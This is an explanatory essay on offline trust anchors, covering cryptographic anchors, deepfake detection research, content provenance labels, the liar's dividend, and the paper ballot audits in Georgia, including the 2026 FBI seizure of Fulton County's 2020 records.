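# Offline trust anchors: how shared facts could stay checkable if digital channels cannot be trusted

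## What an offline trust anchor is and why one might be needed

An offline trust anchor is something outside the digital network that people accept as a starting point for checking other claims. Paper ballots in a sealed box can serve as one when voters doubt a result that computers reported. A word that a family agreed on in advance can serve as one when a caller who sounds like their daughter asks for money. A person can also be an anchor if they were in the room when a video was supposedly filmed. Most offline trust anchors are far older than the internet, and few of the people who look after them use the term.

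The term "trust anchor" comes from computer security, where it means a cryptographic key that a machine accepts without further proof. Interest in offline trust anchors has grown as software for imitating voices, faces and documents has become cheap. Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding the Line*, a Princeton University report on journalism, that the website, public record or voice on the phone that a reporter once used to check a claim may now be fabricated too.

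In that situation, an anchor can offer mostly authentication, which means establishing that a message or record comes from the source it names and that nobody has altered it. Authentication doesn't show that the content is true. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator may establish that the photograph is genuine and still not know whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile; journalists at the New York Times had to ask experts about that. Authentication is also separate from availability, which is whether people can still reach a channel or record when power, phones or the internet fail. A signed web page is no help in a blackout, even if its signature is valid, and a battery radio that still works can carry a forged announcement.

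### Where a chain of checks ends

Most online authentication relies on two mathematical tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. A digital signature also ties the file to a person or organisation. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the file's hash with the secret key to produce a code. Anyone who has the public key can then run a calculation that succeeds only if the holder of the secret key made the code and the file has not changed since.

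Verifying a signature does not show whose public key was used. When a browser opens a bank's site, the site sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to the bank. The browser checks the signature on the certificate with the key of the authority that issued it, then checks that authority's certificate in the same way, and continues until it reaches a key already in its own store. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010), a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, calls that last key the trust anchor. According to one definition in the *trust anchor* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), users trust such a key because a manufacturer built it into hardware or software, or because somebody delivered it securely by another route,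 rather than because another trusted party vouches for it.

An anchor is often distributed as a certificate signed with its own key. This signature proves little, since a forger could sign a forged certificate in the same way. Reddy and Wallace explain that confidence therefore comes from elsewhere, often from comparing the certificate's hash with an authoritative source. Security engineers call this an out-of-band check, which means confirming a message through a different channel from the one it arrived on. A bank customer does the same by hanging up on a supposed employee and calling the number printed on the back of the card.

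Paper records also depend on a chain of trust. A court that accepts a knife as evidence relies on a chain of custody, the documented record of who held the object, when, and under what seals. The record leads back to the officer who first sealed the bag and ends with that officer's word. Such a chain could in principle run back forever or loop round to its own beginning, but then it would not help anyone decide anything. In practice it ends in something that people accept.

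Reddy and Wallace describe two further properties of cryptographic anchors that carry over to offline ones. An anchor has only local significance, because each person or machine that relies on signatures keeps its own set of anchors. A family's code word is useless to a neighbour who has no reason to believe the family ever agreed on it. An anchor also has a scope. Engineers attach limits to a key so that, for instance, one meant for checking timestamps cannot be used to authenticate websites. Paper ballots can settle how many votes a candidate received, but not whether the voters were eligible.

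Keeping records offline makes them harder to alter from a distance, though it doesn't ensure that they are accurate. Someone who controls a network may be able to alter thousands of digital records at once, but altering paper records in five hundred buildings requires access to all of those buildings.

### Three ways a digital channel fails

A channel can work properly and still carry false content. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in the United States received a call in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, report that a political consultant paid a magician $150 to make the audio, using a commercial service that offers cloning for as little as $5 a month. The telephone network delivered the calls normally,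 but a voter who rang the state's election office would have learned that the message was false.

In other cases an intruder takes over a genuine account or piece of equipment. Hijackers did this when they sent false emergency alerts through the transmitters of real American radio stations. The message then comes from the right address, and if the intruder has also stolen the secret key, the message's signature will pass every test. Software that looks for synthetic media may also find nothing, because a person may have typed or spoken the message. It helps to have something the intruder does not hold, such as a second person who must confirm the order, or a statement that the real owner printed and distributed beforehand.

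The mathematics behind digital signatures can also weaken. A signature is convincing only as long as nobody can work out how to produce it without the secret key. If someone does, they can forge signatures without stealing the key. Older signed files then lose some of their value as evidence, because a forger could now produce a file with an old date on it.

On 5 December 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses of this kind. According to Anthropic (2026), researchers at the two companies separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so correcting one faulty program would not remove them. The companies said that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum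 standards, a family of encryption and signature methods that are designed to withstand future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of over several years as they had earlier planned.

They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet tell how far the problem reaches, or even whether it affects signatures as well as encryption. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, thinks the flaws probably affect the older systems that the post-quantum methods are meant to replace. He quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was among those briefed and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. Those two methods secure web traffic, online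 banking and card payments. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, the Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard version of RSA in online finance.

This evidence is no reason to abandon digital signatures, but it matters for trust anchors because moving to new mathematics means distributing new keys. An organisation can introduce a new key over the network by signing it with the old one. If the old method is weak, that introduction is weak too, and the safe course is to compare key fingerprints out of band, through a separate channel, which Reddy and Wallace describe as typical anyway. They also note the drawbacks of doing this and would prefer that only the first set of anchors on a device should need it.

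### How well people and software detect fakes

Listeners and viewers often cannot recognise a fake unaided, which strengthens the case for outside checks. For voices, the most informative experiment on people is still the one by Barrington and colleagues. They recorded 220 American speakers, cloned each voice with the commercial service behind the false Biden call, and recruited 604 listeners in two groups. One group of 304 listened to pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were not warned that some voices were synthetic. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices.

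The other 300 heard single clips and labeled each as real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. This modest skill would be of little practical use if clones were rare. If ten calls in a thousand were clones, a listener with these averages would flag about six of them but also about 323 of the 990 genuine calls, so fewer than 2% of the flagged calls would be clones.

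A much larger data set also shows that listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, using real recordings from interviews and podcasts. Most listeners could not name the speaker. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with Barrington's 83%. But they recognised two real recordings of one person as the same speaker only 69% of the time. Anyone verifying callers by ear would therefore reject many genuine callers as well as accept many clones.

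*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that most estimates of human accuracy fall between 60% and 80%, with a low of 16% for recordings that splice real and synthetic speech together. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found in two British experiments, with 50 listeners each, that clones could sound as real as human voices but not more so. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings, which may have made them easier for the clones to match. Results on training conflict. Some researchers report that practice helps, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that after brief training, listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech changed while their answers did not improve. None of these experiments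 tested a frightened parent on a poor line. Fear would presumably make detection harder, and long familiarity with the real voice would make it easier.

Results for silent video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 clips each of everyday scenes, half of them made with the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%. On average, participants predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in individual judgments were more willing to share the clips and more likely to call a clip human-made. The researchers chose ordinary subjects and removed the sound, so viewers lacked two sources of clues. In an earlier large study of political speeches, cited by Barrington and colleagues, people distinguished fabricated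 from real with at least 80% accuracy.

Deepfake detectors do very well on fakes that resemble their training data but can do much worse on others. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World? (2026)* reports that detectors scoring 99.6% on an older standard collection scored far lower on a benchmark drawn from more than 50,000 video clips, including deepfakes that circulated online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on 2024 social media material in which open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No commercial system in that test reached 90% accuracy. Most of the detectors in *DF26* (2026) did well on an earlier video test but worse on clips from 2026 models. The fastest of those models needed about three minutes on one graphics processor to make each video.

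Most free voice detectors also do badly on current fakes. On a benchmark by the company Podonos, nine of eleven freely downloadable systems scored between 48% and 63%, and one of them labelled every clip fake. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark (2026)* attributes this to training data from 2018 and earlier, and says the gap is why a market for commercial detectors exists. A detection vendor wrote that report, so it should be read with caution. General chatbots are no substitute, since the three tested in *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) failed to recognise Sora videos without watermarks as synthetic in 78% to 95% of prompts.

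### What signed labels prove and how they get lost

Publishers can mark genuine material instead of trying to detect fakes. The leading scheme is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose supporters include Adobe, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each picture, and editing software adds to the manifest as it changes the file. According to Schellmann and colleagues, this digital chain of custody can confirm that a particular camera took the picture and how people edited it afterwards. It cannot confirm that the caption describes the scene accurately, and a C2PA camera pointed at a fake image on a screen would still produce a valid manifest.

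Labels also get lost. One news organisation told Schellmann and colleagues that the software that brought photographs into its newsroom stripped the manifests, and that it had to persuade the supplier to fix this. It then changed archive systems and feared that it had lost the manifests again. Its publishing system still does not support the standard, so any remaining labels are lost before readers see the pictures. Social media platforms regularly strip such data too, including platforms whose owners sit on the standard's steering committee. Some photographers in dangerous places choose cameras without the feature because an authoritarian government could use the manifest to trace them. Since so many genuine pictures have no label, a missing label does not prove that a picture is fake.

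AI companies watermark their own output so that people can identify it as AI-generated, but detectors can miss the watermarks. Google's SynthID covers only material from Google's tools. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that SynthID can be unreliable after heavy compression or editing and that it missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image.

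### The liar's dividend

Fakes also help people deny something real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. As the public learns that convincing forgeries exist, someone caught in a genuine recording can call it a forgery. The denial takes almost no effort, and it works even if nobody has made a fake.

*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, by the philosopher Regina Rini (2020), describes early cases in which people disputed recordings. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of harassment and released a recording. Fukuda replied that he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it through his own body. The public did not believe him and he resigned. Late that year opponents of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, claimed that a video of him was machine-made. It was probably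 genuine, but the accusation contributed to an attempted coup. People can now use detection software to make such claims seem scientific. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported in May 2026 that people had used detection tools to cast doubt on an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, at a cafe.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals and then of a hypothetical reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. These false dismissals raised support for the politician across party lines, and did more than silence or an apology. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, the kind of evidence that worries people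 most. It is uncertain whether video would hold up as well today, since the experiments predate generators such as Sora 2.

### The dispute over recordings as a backstop

How much this matters depends on what recordings did before. Rini argues that they supported trust in testimony. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and believing a stranger is reasonable partly because strangers have a reputation to lose. Recordings strengthen this incentive to tell the truth. They correct particular lies, as the White House tapes did when they exposed Richard Nixon in 1974, but Rini thinks their more important effect is on everyone who speaks about public events knowing that a camera may have been running. She calls this the epistemic backstop.

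Rini predicts a series of "backstop crises", public disputes over whether a recording is real. These disputes do harm even if nobody believes the fake, because people learn from them that no recording is conclusive. People would then trust a recording, like a painting, only as far as they trust its maker, so recordings would become another form of testimony and could no longer serve as an independent check on it. To the objection that society survived Photoshop, Rini replies, among other things, that moving images grip people more, and that a forger using machine learning can fabricate a second recording when a sceptic asks for corroboration.

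In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote denies that recordings ever had this independence. Anyone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, and the same is true of cameras. Viewers could trust news photographs because newsrooms punished manipulation. Fakes make an already imperfect practice less reliable, so the loss is one of degree. Much of the history supports him. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert used hired actors and pasted-on heads to make pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune. Newspaper pictures became more dependable when photographers took on journalism's commitment to facts and made "faker" an insult. Habgood-Coote says he is not arguing that deepfakes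 are harmless, but he thinks people are treating a social problem as a technical one.

Parts of both arguments have aged badly. He called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stressed the skill and the many images needed to make them, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 have made those claims out of date. Rini wrote that within a few years people might have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers. Six years later there is no sign of that, and Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* observes that the collapse commentators expected in 2018 did not happen. The historical argument has held up better than the forecast. The experiments of Schiff and her colleagues, in which false denials failed against video, support it, though the reservation about their date still applies.

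This disagreement affects what one should expect of an offline anchor. In Rini's account, a ballot or a sealed document is attractive because it might replace the backstop with a physical trace that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Habgood-Coote's account implies that no object can do that. A ballot box deserves trust because of the people who seal it, watch it and count its contents, and a chain-of-custody form supports his view because it is a list of people. He also suggests that sources of testimony may check one another, with none of them as the foundation. An offline record would then be valuable chiefly because it fails for different reasons from a digital one, so a single attack is unlikely to corrupt both.

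Under either account, people may still not accept the result. Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, argues that a certificate of authenticity is meaningless to citizens who distrust the certifier. This applies to paper certificates as much as to digital ones. He also argues that many online audiences have stopped caring whether content is genuine, but he offers little data for this claim.

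## Paper ballots and hand audits in the United States

American elections use an offline anchor more routinely than almost any other institution. Computers count nearly all the votes, but officials keep the paper ballots in sealed boxes so that people can later check the count against a record the software cannot change. The Brennan Center for Justice estimated that about 98% of votes in the 2024 presidential election had a paper record, up from roughly four in five in 2016. The main exception was Louisiana, which used paperless machines statewide. A Texas law gave the state's last paperless counties until September 2026 to switch, so the share was probably a little higher in the November 2026 midterms.

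Paper ballots and hand audits rest on a principle called software independence, which Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and John Wack of NIST set out in their 2006 paper *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems*. No test can prove that a large program has no errors, or that a machine on election day is running the version the testers examined. Rivest and Wack therefore put the requirement on the voting system as a whole. A system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. If a hidden fault changes the winner, there must be evidence that would reveal the change. A paperless touchscreen fails the test because its software writes the only record of the vote. Rivest and Wack also define a stronger form, in which officials can correct the outcome from the remaining evidence without holding the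 election again.

Paper ballots make it possible to detect problems with voting software, but only if someone examines them. A state that stored its ballots for two years without opening the boxes would learn nothing from them about its software.

### The path of one ballot

Georgia shows most of the steps, and people have fought over its ballots more than any other state's. Most voters there choose candidates on a touchscreen called a ballot-marking device, which prints a sheet listing their choices in words and in a QR code. Mail voters fill in ovals with a pen. In *Ballot Image Audit Report*, a study for the state by the company Enhanced Voting, Wilson, Musick and colleagues (2026) counted 2,038,067 printed sheets among the 2,081,900 ballots of the May 2026 primary. Voters can read the words before they scan the sheet, but the scanner reads the QR code, or the ovals on a hand-marked ballot.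 It stores the choices as a cast vote record, which is used to calculate the totals, and keeps a picture of the sheet.

When the polls close, workers also print a paper tape from the scanner that shows each candidate's total and the number of sheets the machine has scanned in its lifetime. In *Pitts v. United States* (2026), Judge J.P. Boulee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia compared this lifetime counter to a car's odometer. The poll manager and two witnesses must sign the tape. Signed tallies like these can themselves serve as a trust anchor, as Venezuela's opposition showed in 2024, but Georgia uses them only as a backup to the memory cards.

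The ballots go into containers with numbered seals. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, a summary by a non-profit group that tracks voting equipment, officials must log the seal numbers before and after a hand audit and keep a chain of custody throughout. The seals can only show that somebody opened a container. Officials also compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, which would expose added forged ballots but not a one-for-one swap. Georgia's 2020 election director told the FBI that nobody could tell if someone had replaced real ballots with the same number of fictitious ones, although he thought this barely possible on any scale with so many people in the room.

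For an audit, each county prepares a ballot manifest, which lists its batches of ballots and the number of sheets in each. A random draw then decides which batches people will count. On 12 November 2026, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the starting number, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Audit software turns such a number into a list of batches by a fixed calculation that anyone with the number and the manifests can repeat. The dice therefore guard against an official choosing which batches to count. County workers fetch the batches and count them by hand, and the law requires them to do this in public.

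### When the counting can stop

Counting every ballot by hand is slow and usually unnecessary. A risk-limiting audit is a hand check of randomly drawn ballots that caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome. Auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot, and the full count shows who won. *BRAVO*, by Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates (2012), sets out a simple version called a ballot-polling audit because it resembles an opinion poll of the ballots. It needs only the reported totals from the voting machines.

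Let s be the reported winner's share of the votes for the two leading candidates. The auditors keep a test value that starts at 1. For each sampled ballot, they multiply the value by 2s if the ballot shows a vote for the reported winner, or by 2(1 − s) if it shows a vote for the loser. They stop when the value reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, the largest chance of confirming a wrong winner that they will accept. With a risk limit of 5%, that value is 20.

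If the machines reported 55% of the vote for the winner, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the value by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. If the paper ballots agree with the machines and the first 600 sampled split 330 to 270, the value is about 20.2 and the audit ends. If the paper ballots show a tie and the sample splits 300 to 300, the value is about 0.05 and the auditors must continue.

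The target of 20 keeps the chance that the audit misses a wrong outcome to at most 5%. If the reported winner actually tied, each sampled ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the test value, and the average multiplier is half of 2s plus half of 2(1 − s), which is exactly 1. The test value then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. If the reported winner actually lost, the odds are worse than fair, so the chance is even lower. People often misread the 5% as the probability that a certified result is wrong, but that also depends on how likely an error was before the audit.

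When the reported result is right, the audit takes about 608 ballots on average if s is 0.55 and about 15,000 if s is 0.51. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so the same 15,000 would be enough for a city or for the whole country. It does depend on the margin, and a margin five times smaller requires a sample about twenty-five times larger. Joe Biden beat Donald Trump in Georgia in 2020 by about a quarter of a percentage point. At that margin the rule would require about a million ballots, drawn one at a time from five million, and Georgia's officials instead counted all five million by hand.

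If a scanner's record can be matched to a particular paper ballot, auditors can compare the two directly. About 300 ballots are then enough to audit a contest with a two-point margin, if the auditors find no errors. Polling-place scanners usually make this matching impossible because they drop the ballots into a bin in no recoverable order, which protects the secrecy of the vote.

Georgia's present method lies between the two. The state tested audits of individual ballots in 2019 and 2020 but drew whole batches in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Workers hand-count every sheet in a drawn batch and compare the result with the machine's total for that batch. With a two-point margin and perfect agreement between the counts, the standard calculation for such audits gives about 150 draws. Workers handle far more paper than in a ballot-polling audit, since the batches counted after the November 2026 election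 held 1,750 ballots on average, but they don't have to find individual sheets within a box.

Batch audits also have a weakness that ballot polling does not, because they rely on the machine totals for each batch. Someone who controlled the election computers and already knew which batches the dice had chosen could restore the honest totals in those batches and move the false votes into the others. The state therefore has to fix the batch totals before the draw. For both of its earlier 2026 audits, Georgia put the batch totals for the whole state into one file and posted the file's hash on social media. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) tells readers to compute the hash of the published file and compare it with a post from 11:52 a.m. on 28 May, the day the audit began. The post is an advance commitment,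 a statement fixed and distributed beforehand so that others can check later claims against it, and it works only if it comes before the dice are rolled. The post is itself digital, but many people can see it at once and save a copy.

### What Georgia's 2026 audits found

All three statewide hand audits either confirmed the winners at a 5% risk limit or found differences well within the normal error of hand counting. After the 19 May primary, counties hand-counted 706 batches in two contests and matched the machine count on over 99% of votes. After the 16 June runoff, they hand-counted 401 batches and matched the machine count on over 99.99% of votes, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

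Georgia's audit after the 3 November 2026 midterms was the largest in the state's history because the legislature had voted in a special session to cover many more contests. It covered 20 contests, 600 batches and 1,050,204 ballots, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Some ballots were used to check more than one contest, so there were 1,539,171 comparisons in all. About 0.02% of them, or some 300, showed a mismatch. Democrats had swept the statewide offices, and Brad Raffensperger, who ran the audit, was a Republican.

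Small differences between hand and machine counts are normal because tired people miscount. *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (Georgia CEO, 2024) reports that in the presidential audit, 381 of 442 batches matched the machine counts exactly and the other 61 were within the expected error. A percentage such as "over 99%" is therefore not very informative without the risk calculation, which shows whether the differences were too small to have changed the winner.

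The state also pays for a different check, which uses the scanners' images instead of the paper ballots. Enhanced Voting's software reads the printed words or pen marks on each image and compares them with the cast vote record. Wilson and colleagues found discrepancies on 159 ballots in May and on 23 of the 1,111,856 ballots in June. None changed the result of any of the 1,876 contests. County reviewers had read the voter's marks differently on 74 of the 159 ballots, and another 69 came from files that counties had exported at different times.

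In the other 16 cases, the voting system had misread a machine-printed ballot. After officials in Candler County disqualified a candidate, the touchscreens and one scanner had different versions of the contest. The scanner shifted votes out of place on 12 ballots, so a "Yes" to a school sales tax could become a "No". In Fulton County, a scanner attached the record of an earlier ballot to a later one three times, so the system counted the wrong votes. Rivest and Wack had errors like these in mind. The software failed without warning, but the words on the sheet were right and somebody compared them with the record.

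An image audit cannot replace a hand count, because the images come from the same scanners that count the votes. An intruder with full control of a scanner could in principle alter both the images and the counts. The two audits partly make up for each other's gaps, since the image audit covers every ballot and the hand audit checks the paper itself.

Georgia's 2020 hand count found more than 5,000 ballots, most of them in Floyd and Fayette counties, that were missing from the totals because workers had not scanned them or had not uploaded a memory card. Biden's lead shrank, but he still won. Georgia's law does not say whether a hand audit is binding, and the 2020 hand totals did not replace the reported ones. The state certified a machine recount instead.

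### Whether voters read what the machine prints

All of these audits depend on the paper recording what the voters wanted. That is a safe assumption when voters mark their ballots by hand. A ballot-marking device, however, is a computer that prints the voter's choices. If it prints the wrong name in both the text and the QR code, every later count, by machine or by hand, will repeat the error. Only the voter can catch it, in the few seconds before the sheet goes into the scanner.

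In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard and colleagues tested how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. They set up a realistic polling place in public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and recruited 241 people to vote on real voting machines that they had altered to print one wrong vote on each ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their printout at all, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

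At these rates, a careful attack would be hard to notice. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a contest with a one-point margin. An attacker needs to switch about 500 votes to erase it. If 6.6% of the affected voters speak up, poll workers across the area receive about 33 complaints, mixed in with complaints from voters who pressed the wrong name by mistake.

Later work suggests that voters can spot changes to their printed ballots but mostly don't look for them. Philip Kortum, Michael Byrne and Julie Whitmore ran a mock election in 2020 with 108 participants. Most never examined the altered printout, but about three-quarters of those who did noticed the change. In a 2022 follow-up, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots? Absolutely*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues told every participant to check the printout against a list of the votes they had meant to cast. The participants made 4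 mistakes in 1,440 contests. But when University of Georgia researchers watched people vote in the state in November 2020, fewer than half looked at the printed ballot for even a second or so.

Bernhard and colleagues found that spoken reminders from poll workers helped, as did giving voters a written list of candidates to vote from. They doubted that the gains would be enough in a close election if everybody used the machines. Lists are also easier to supply in an experiment, because the researchers choose the candidates, while voters at a real polling place would have to bring their own.

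Critics of ballot-marking devices have a second argument, which would apply even if voters checked carefully. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*, point out that a voter who notices a wrong name can get a fresh ballot but cannot prove that the machine was at fault. Officials who receive such complaints cannot tell an attack from voters' own mistakes. Even if they conclude that machines altered votes, they cannot correct the count, because they cannot tell the altered ballots that voters missed from the accurate ones, so they would have to hold the election again. Appel and his colleagues would therefore give the devices only to voters who need or ask for them and have everyone else mark ballots by hand.

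J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan and a co-author of the Ann Arbor study, examined Georgia's model of ballot-marking device for a lawsuit and found several ways to install malicious software on it. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the flaws in 2022 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used them in an election.

Defenders of the devices also have good arguments. Blind voters and many voters with other disabilities can mark a ballot privately on such a machine but often cannot with a pen. The machine can also print any version of the ballot on demand, which matters in a primary like Georgia's in May, which had 16,003 versions. And it leaves no doubtful marks. Wilson and colleagues' figures for May show discrepancies in 143 of 43,833 hand-marked ballots, or about one in 300, and in 16 of more than two million machine-printed ones. In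 McDuffie County in June, the voting system counted seven clearly marked hand ballots as blank in one contest. The cause was possibly a printing fault that had already forced workers to copy 129 other hand ballots onto machine-printed sheets.

State officials emphasized this comparison, but it is weaker than it looks. An announcement published in The Citizen as *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) was accurate about the June runoff, but 16 machine-printed ballots had discrepancies in May. Nearly half of the May discrepancies in hand-marked ballots came from the mismatched export files, not from misread ballots. More importantly, the image audit checks whether the scanner's record matches the sheet, but it cannot check whether the sheet matches the voter's wishes, which is the point in dispute. People can examine and argue about an ambiguous pen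 mark later, but a wrong name printed by a machine looks clear, so the sheet shows no sign of the error.

The QR code is a separate and smaller problem. Voters cannot read it, so in theory it could differ from the words beside it. But people count the words in a hand audit, which would reveal a mismatch. Wilson and colleagues have examined nearly 10 million of these sheets over four Georgia elections, and in the rare cases where they decoded the QR code by hand, it always matched the words. According to the Georgia Recorder (2026), a 2024 law still barred the codes from the official count after 1 July 2026, and the special session that expanded the audits also met to deal with that deadline.

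The experiments favour the critics on security. Catching a fault that only voters can detect requires many of them to check their printed ballots, and nobody has shown a practical way to make ordinary voters do so. But no ballot-marking device is known to have been rigged to print the wrong names in a real election. Voters who cannot hold a pen usually have to choose between the machine and another person's help.

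### The seizure of Fulton County's ballots

Software independence addresses faulty computers but not who holds the paper records. That question became urgent in January 2026 in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. Georgia had counted its 2020 presidential votes three times, twice by machine and once by hand, and Biden won each count. Trump and his allies kept saying that fraud in Fulton had cost him the state. On 28 January, FBI agents with a search warrant took the 2020 records from the county's election warehouse. According to a February order in *Pitts v. United States*, they took 656 boxes. The boxes held more than a million pieces of paper.

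The investigation had begun with a referral from Kurt Olsen, the president's appointee for election security. In the affidavit for the warrant, Special Agent Hugh Raymond Evans listed problems with the county's election. Almost 18,000 scanner images from the recount were missing, and workers had scanned some ballots more than once. Tapes covering about 315,000 ballots lacked proper signatures. People who took part in the hand count remembered "pristine" absentee ballots with no folds, although voters must fold a ballot to fit it in the envelope. Evans did not assert that the deficiencies were intentional, but wrote that they would be crimes if they were.

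Many of these problems were real, and some affected how far the paper ballots could be trusted. An independent monitor had called the county's handling of absentee ballots "extremely sloppy" and reported unattended ballots, unsealed bags and auditors who did not write down seal numbers. One witness counted 36 errors in the hand audit's batch tallies, including duplicate entries and batches wrongly recorded as unanimous. The monitor and a later state review board both found no sign of fraud. The ballots that workers had scanned twice appeared to favour Trump. The county's expert, Ryan Macias, explained that some absentee ballots are never folded because workers copy the votes of soldiers and overseas citizens from ordinary paper onto new ballots that a scanner can read.

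Fulton County asked the court to order the boxes returned. In the *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026), its lawyers wrote that the FBI had taken the "original—and only—copy" of the records. They also wanted detailed documentation of what agents had taken and how they had handled it. In the United States' *Response in Opposition to Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026), Justice Department lawyers replied that the county was trying to disrupt a criminal investigation and was not the proper party, since the records had been in the custody of the clerk of the county court.

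Boulee ruled for the government on 6 May. Courts may order evidence returned before charges are filed only in exceptional cases, and he found that the county had not shown that the government acted with "callous disregard" for its constitutional rights. But KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that he called parts of the affidavit "problematic" and "troubling", and one part "misleading". The Washington Examiner's *Judge denies Fulton County bid to retrieve 2020 ballots seized by FBI* (2026) reports that he thought the result might have been different during an active election.

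Boulee found that the county did not need the boxes. The FBI had scanned the records and given the county digital copies, which he thought were enough to answer accusations about 2020. He also noted that the clerk had once asked permission to destroy the records, and that the county's elections director had told agents they could "make paper airplanes" with them. The county had devoted one sentence of its motion to chain of custody, and Boulee answered that the FBI had seized the records partly to investigate problems with it.

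This may well be the right reading of the rule on returning property, but it overlooks part of what a ballot is for. A scan cannot show whether a sheet was ever folded, whether its paper feels different from the rest or whether somebody made the marks with a stamp, and the FBI's witnesses claimed to have seen exactly these things. Only the originals can settle these questions, and the federal government now holds them, while the county has digital copies that the government made. The county also said that some of the copies were unreadable, and Boulee told it to ask for better ones.

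The three counts of 2020 took place while the county still held the ballots, so the seizure does not weaken them. The result of any new count would depend on how the FBI had kept the ballots since January, and people who distrust the FBI could reject it on the same grounds others had for rejecting the county's results. Seals and custody forms work best when neither side in a dispute has access to the ballots without the other.

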